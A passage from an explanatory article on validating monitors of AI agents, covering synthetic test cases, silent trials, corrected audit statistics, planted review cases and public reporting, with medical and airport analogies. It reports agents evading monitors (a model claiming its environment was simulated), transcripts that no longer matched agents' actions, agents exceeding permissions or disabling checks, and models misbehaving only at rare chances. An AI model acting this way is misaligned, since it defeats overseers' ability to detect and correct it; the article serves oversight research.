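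Evaluators often argue that their test cases are harder to catch than real ones, so the real miss rate should be lower than the measured one. Griffin and colleagues object that the harder the cases are, the easier it is for a company to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic. They add that with milder cases, it is difficult to show that they are harder than what the monitor will face, because an artefact can make a case easier or harder to catch. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, says that showing synthetic cases are representative is a difficult, unsolved problem.

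A company therefore needs the other tests to get evidence that synthetic positives cannot provide. It should still test the monitor on synthetic positives first, because that takes little work and can rule out a bad monitor before anyone spends months on a better test.

### Real incidents kept out of development

Real incidents can contain features that evaluators did not think to include in synthetic cases. In Anthropic's replay, the offline monitor rarely flagged Mythos 5 because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. As far as Griffin and colleagues know, no published set of synthetic cases had produced that kind of reasoning, and no earlier evaluation had revealed the weakness.

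Replaying past incidents is a fair test of a monitor only if its developers did not use those incidents to build or tune it. A company could reserve every second incident for a test set that only the evaluators can access. Publishing a transcript helps other researchers but may spoil it as a test, because later models may be trained on it.

A perfect score on a few incidents proves little. By the zero-failure calculation at 95% confidence, a monitor that catches 20 out of 20 could still have a sensitivity of only 86%, and it would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show a sensitivity of at least 95%. This assumes that the incidents are independent and typical of those the monitor will face. Incidents in which several copies of a model do the same thing are not independent. Known incidents are not typical, because somebody had to notice them. They also come from older models, and the next model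 may misbehave differently.

Companies could pool their incidents to get more cases for testing monitors, though their agents use different tools, so results from one company's incidents may not apply to another's agents. They could also test on less serious incidents, which are more common. If a monitor misses many of those, there is little reason to trust it on worse ones.

### A silent trial on live traffic

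A silent trial, in which nobody acts on the alarms, uses real harmless cases and so avoids the main weakness of simulated traffic.

Suppose a monitor reads 200,000 transcripts in two weeks and raises 400 alarms. Reviewers check a random 100 of the alarms and find five correct. The precision is about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 11%. About 380 of the alarms are false, so the false-positive rate is about 0.19%. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the alert load is just under five hours of work a day. If the company stores the monitor's scores, it can calculate the load at other thresholds before choosing one.

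The trial should last long enough to include unusual periods, such as the weeks before a product launch, and it has to cover the places where the company intends to use the monitor. A trial run for two quiet weeks in one engineering team would poorly predict the number of alerts across the whole company.

Keeping the alarms silent also prevents them from affecting the results, as live alerts may have done in some of the sepsis studies. But a silent trial cannot show how agents respond to being blocked or how well people handle the alarms.

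A silent trial can also leave the company unprotected. Doctors kept treating patients during Dutta and colleagues' trial, but an AI agent may have nobody else watching it. A company can keep its existing monitor switched on and have a small separate team read the new monitor's alarms, intervening only in serious cases.

### Verification bias

None of these tests measures how much real misbehaviour the monitor misses in live traffic. To measure that, people have to read transcripts the monitor did not flag.

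Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 transcripts and leaves a million unflagged. Reviewers read only the flagged ones and find 200 real cases of misbehaviour. The monitor's sensitivity then appears to be 100%, because it flagged every case the reviewers know about. This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which cases people check. Doctors have the same problem with a new diagnostic test if they perform biopsies mainly on patients who test positive.

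Suppose that the reviewers also read 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find three real cases. They now know of 203 real cases, 200 of them flagged, so a simple count gives a sensitivity of 98.5%. This estimate is still far too high, because they read every flagged transcript but only one in a hundred of the others, so each of the three cases represents about a hundred.

The statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. For a monitor, it can be written as

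sensitivity = (F × p_F) / (F × p_F + U × p_U)

F is the number of flagged transcripts and p_F is the share of them that reviewers find to be dangerous. U and p_U are the same quantities for unflagged transcripts. With the numbers above,

(1,000 × 0.2) / (1,000 × 0.2 + 1,000,000 × 0.0003) = 200 / 500 = 40%

The monitor missed about 300 cases, and its sensitivity is 40%. The false-positive rate needs almost no correction, because nearly all the unflagged transcripts are harmless.

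The correction works only if the audited transcripts are representative of the unflagged ones. Employee reports do not meet this condition, because employees report what they happen to notice. The MASAI trial avoided the problem by following every woman.

The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 60 to 880, so the sensitivity could be from 19% to 76%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, reviewers would have to find about 96 of them, which would require reading 320,000 transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript, that would take one person about 27 years of full-time work.

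Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. Dangerous cases are extremely rare in an audit, so reviewers may overlook them, as radiologists did with rare cancers. If reviewers recognize only 70% of the dangerous transcripts they read, the estimate based on the three they found should be about 430 misses instead of 300. Reviewers can also make the estimate too high, since wrongly labeling one harmless transcript in 10,000 as dangerous would add about 100 misses. A second person should check every case the audit finds, and the evaluators should add some known cases to measure how many the reviewers overlook.

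### Audits weighted by risk

A random audit usually finds no examples of very rare harms. Suppose the monitor flagged ten catastrophic cases and missed another ten among the million unflagged transcripts, so its sensitivity is 50%. An audit of 10,000 unflagged transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including any of the ten misses. If it includes none, the zero-failure bound allows up to about 300 misses, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

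Auditors can do better by reading more of the transcripts in which serious harm is most likely. These might be ones where an agent changed permissions, used a sensitive system or scored just below the monitor's threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts show these signs and contain eight of the ten misses. The auditors read 5,000 from this group and 5,000 from the rest.

| | High-risk transcripts | All other unflagged transcripts |
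|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Real misses | 8 | 2 |
| Number audited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance of auditing each one | 1 in 2 | 1 in 198 |

This audit has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one miss, for the same amount of work. To estimate the total, the auditors count each miss they find as the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the chance that the auditors select case i. They would typically find four misses in the high-risk group, and each counts as two, so the estimate would be eight. One miss found in the other group would add 198 to the estimate.

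If the signs of risk turn out to be poor, the estimate becomes less precise, but it is still correct on average as long as every transcript has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The auditors therefore need to keep reading some transcripts that look low-risk, even though they will rarely find anything.

A weighted audit is good at finding failures but cannot rule them out. If the auditors find nothing in the 5,000 low-risk transcripts, that group could still contain almost 600 misses. The signs of risk should also come from a source other than the monitor, because if the monitor picks the high-risk transcripts, the auditors may look hardest where it already works well.

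### Threat images at airport checkpoints

The audits measure what the monitor misses, but not what filters and human reviewers miss afterwards. Airports can test staff on the job for dangers they almost never see.

In threat image projection, software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag while an airport screener examines it. If the screener raises an alarm, a message says the threat was a test; otherwise, it says the screener missed one. The airport learns how often its staff detect the images when they are working with real bags and queues and ordinary fatigue.

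Airports have used these results to study what affects detection. *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) found that trained screeners detected more projected threats at the checkpoint, including items that had not appeared in the training. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used the same kind of data and found that detection declined during a session when bags arrived quickly. An airport can respond by shortening sessions at busy times.

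The tests may also keep screeners alert by making threats less rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), 125 new US screeners searched simulated bags. They did better on rare threats after a session with many threats and immediate feedback, though they also became more willing to raise an alarm.

Projected images test only one part of a checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests included items hidden on the investigators' bodies, which an image projected into a bag cannot imitate.

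### Planting cases in the review queue

An AI company can mix synthetic examples of misbehaviour into its live transcripts without telling the reviewers which transcripts are synthetic. To test the whole pipeline, including the monitor and its filters, it should insert the examples before the monitor reads the transcripts.

| Stage | Planted cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Inserted into live traffic | 100 |
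| Flagged by the monitor | 90 |
| Kept by the filter | 54 |
| Recognized by reviewers | 43 |

The pipeline catches 43% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 53%. The filter loses the most cases, so it is the first place to look for improvements. The company can also record how long each case took to reach a person.

Planting test cases makes dangerous transcripts more common in the reviewers' queue. If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and one is dangerous, adding five planted cases raises the dangerous share from 2% to 11%. This may make reviewers better at finding the real one, but the benefit could fade if the company stops planting cases. A high score from a single week of testing is therefore weaker evidence of later performance than the same score from a permanent program.

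Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted cases. To check for this, the company can ask them to guess which cases were planted before revealing the answer. If they guess much better than chance, the test partly measures their ability to recognize planted cases.

A realistic planted case could lead someone to shut down an important system. To prevent this, somebody outside the review team should keep a list of the planted cases and reveal each one after the reviewer's decision but before anyone acts on it. The US Transportation Security Administration had a similar worry about threat image projection, which inserts images of fake threats into airport X-ray scans. According to congressional auditors, the agency turned it off after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it feared delays and panic, and brought it back in 2003.

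### After a new model, task or monitor

A validation result applies to a particular combination of agent, task and monitor. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland. In that study, models that predicted deaths in hospital could remain effective for more than a year after training, then gradually declined. AI companies replace their agents much more often than once a year, so a yearly check would be too late.

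| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New agent model | New synthetic positives made with that model, alert load and a fresh audit |
| New task or tool | Synthetic positives for the new harms and a silent trial on the new traffic |
| New monitor, prompt or threshold | All the earlier positives and held-out incidents, with the old and new monitors running side by side |

Old test cases remain useful after an update because training on new cases can make a model worse at old ones. Guan and colleagues warn that a medical model may lose its ability to recognize rare conditions this way.

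A monitor's probabilities can also become inaccurate while its discrimination stays the same. In a nine-year study that Guan and colleagues cite, models of acute kidney injury continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates. An alarm threshold based on those predictions would then be wrong, even though the AUC had barely changed.

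Between full tests, a company can watch for changes in the number of alarms, the distribution of scores or the length of transcripts. These checks need no labels, so the company can run them every day. They detect changes but don't measure the monitor's accuracy, so an unexpected change should lead to a new audit.

Some changes to the agents need more than a routine re-test. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) focuses especially on designs that let models reason, or communicate with each other, in internal numbers instead of readable text. It proposes that companies publish evidence on how architecture and training methods affect monitoring. A company could then find out, before building a model, that the design will weaken its monitor, while it is still easy to choose another.

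### What GovAI and METR want companies to report

Outsiders can judge a company's monitoring only if the company publishes the right results. GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what share of synthetic attack transcripts the pipeline sends to human reviewers.
3. Report what share of those transcripts the reviewers escalate.
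4. Report the delay between an attack and its detection.
5. Make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that might occur, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

In October 2026, METR published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. Its section on monitoring has four questions, which Griffin and colleagues quote. The table lists them beside GovAI's recommendations.

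| METR's question | Closest figure in GovAI's list |
|---|---|
| Which agents does the company monitor? | Share of outputs monitored |
| Can agents break the monitoring system? | None |
| Can agents hide attacks from the monitors? | Share of synthetic attacks sent to human reviewers |
| Can agents get attacks past people, even after a monitor has flagged them? | Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate |

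METR's question about breaking the system matters because every test described so far depends on transcripts that accurately record what the agents did. During the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, some recorded commands and outputs no longer matched the agents' actions, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should therefore protect the systems that record and display transcripts as carefully as other critical security systems. Evaluators can also compare a sample of transcripts with separate server or network logs.

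GovAI's list includes detection delay, but METR's four questions do not. Neither directly covers the false-positive rate or the results of random audits. Without such audits, a company could report excellent results on synthetic attacks and still have no estimate of how much real misbehaviour its monitor misses.

Even the share of activity that a company monitors can be hard to establish, and this was one of the main questions in the three-week exercise that METR and Redwood Research employees conducted at OpenAI. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that they had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. Their internal report covered the system as it stood on July 21 and did not evaluate changes OpenAI was already making.

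Outside evaluators may need to repeat such work regularly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) suggest that companies make specific claims for evaluators to test. The first three they propose are that monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue deployment, and can themselves be trusted. The third matters because companies often build their monitors from their own models.

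### How regulators handle medical AI

Medicine has more experience with this kind of validation but does it inconsistently. Guan and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence. The sepsis studies show better practice, including a silent trial and separate thresholds for each hospital. An AI company could likewise validate its monitor separately for software engineering, safety research and customer support instead of relying on one average.

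The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025. It traditionally reviews a device before sale and may require another review after a significant change. This suits frequently updated software poorly, so in 2022 Congress authorized the agency to approve predetermined change control plans. The FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024.

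In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing section includes the results an updated version must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other significant changes still need a new review.

An AI company could voluntarily do the same. Before releasing a new agent internally, it would publish the tests its monitor must pass and what it will do if the monitor fails, such as restricting the agent's access. Setting the standard in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But this is a weaker check than the FDA's power to refuse to authorize a plan, because the company could lower its own standard.

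A change plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, but patients, clinical practice and equipment also change. In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources work, what should trigger a closer look, how to respond when performance declines and how users' behaviour affects the results. The agency noted that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks may not predict how a device will perform as conditions change. The request set no requirements, so even an established safety regulator was still working out how to monitor AI after approval.

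### Cost, privacy and untested catastrophes

The full sequence of tests takes a lot of work. One person would need about ten months to audit 10,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, and the company would have to repeat the audit. Language models could do much of the first reading at far lower cost, but they may overlook the same cases as the monitor. A monitor that supplements strict limits on what an agent can do needs less validation than one used to justify removing them. A company that cannot run all the tests can still use the monitor, but it should not give its agents more access on the assumption that the monitor works.

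Audits also intrude on people's privacy, because auditors read sessions that nobody had reason to suspect. When employees use coding agents, their company can warn them, remove personal details and restrict who reads the sample. Reading customers' conversations is harder to justify, and laws or contracts may forbid it. Auditing only the customers who consent would reintroduce selection bias if they use the system differently from others.

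Publishing the results also has risks. An agent that knew which systems were unmonitored could choose to work in those systems, and details of a monitor's weaknesses could help people misuse a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some relevant information is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions and supporting evidence.

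That arrangement leaves the public dependent on the evaluators' judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about the speed of AI research, not monitoring, but it shows how confidentiality can work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. A similar report on monitoring could keep the technical details secret and publish GovAI's figures, which reveal much less about how to evade a monitor.

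In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader case for publication. Companies and evaluators increasingly talk about "verifying" and "auditing" safety, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Researchers cannot develop standards for such evidence if they cannot examine the basis for the conclusions they are given. Likewise, outsiders cannot judge whether synthetic positives resemble real misbehaviour without at least some examples and an account of how the evaluators made them.

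The hardest objection is that nobody has a real AI catastrophe to test a monitor on. Smaller incidents are a partial substitute, because a catastrophe could begin with steps that agents have already taken, such as exceeding their permissions or switching off a check. A monitor that reliably catches those steps could stop some disasters early. But a model might behave well on ordinary tasks and misbehave only when it had a rare chance to do serious harm. An audit of past transcripts would not find that behaviour, and Griffin and colleagues accept that even a monitor that withstood their strongest synthetic attacks might not be reliable in deployment. For such harms, a company also needs safeguards that work when the monitor raises no alarm, such as limits on what its agents can reach.
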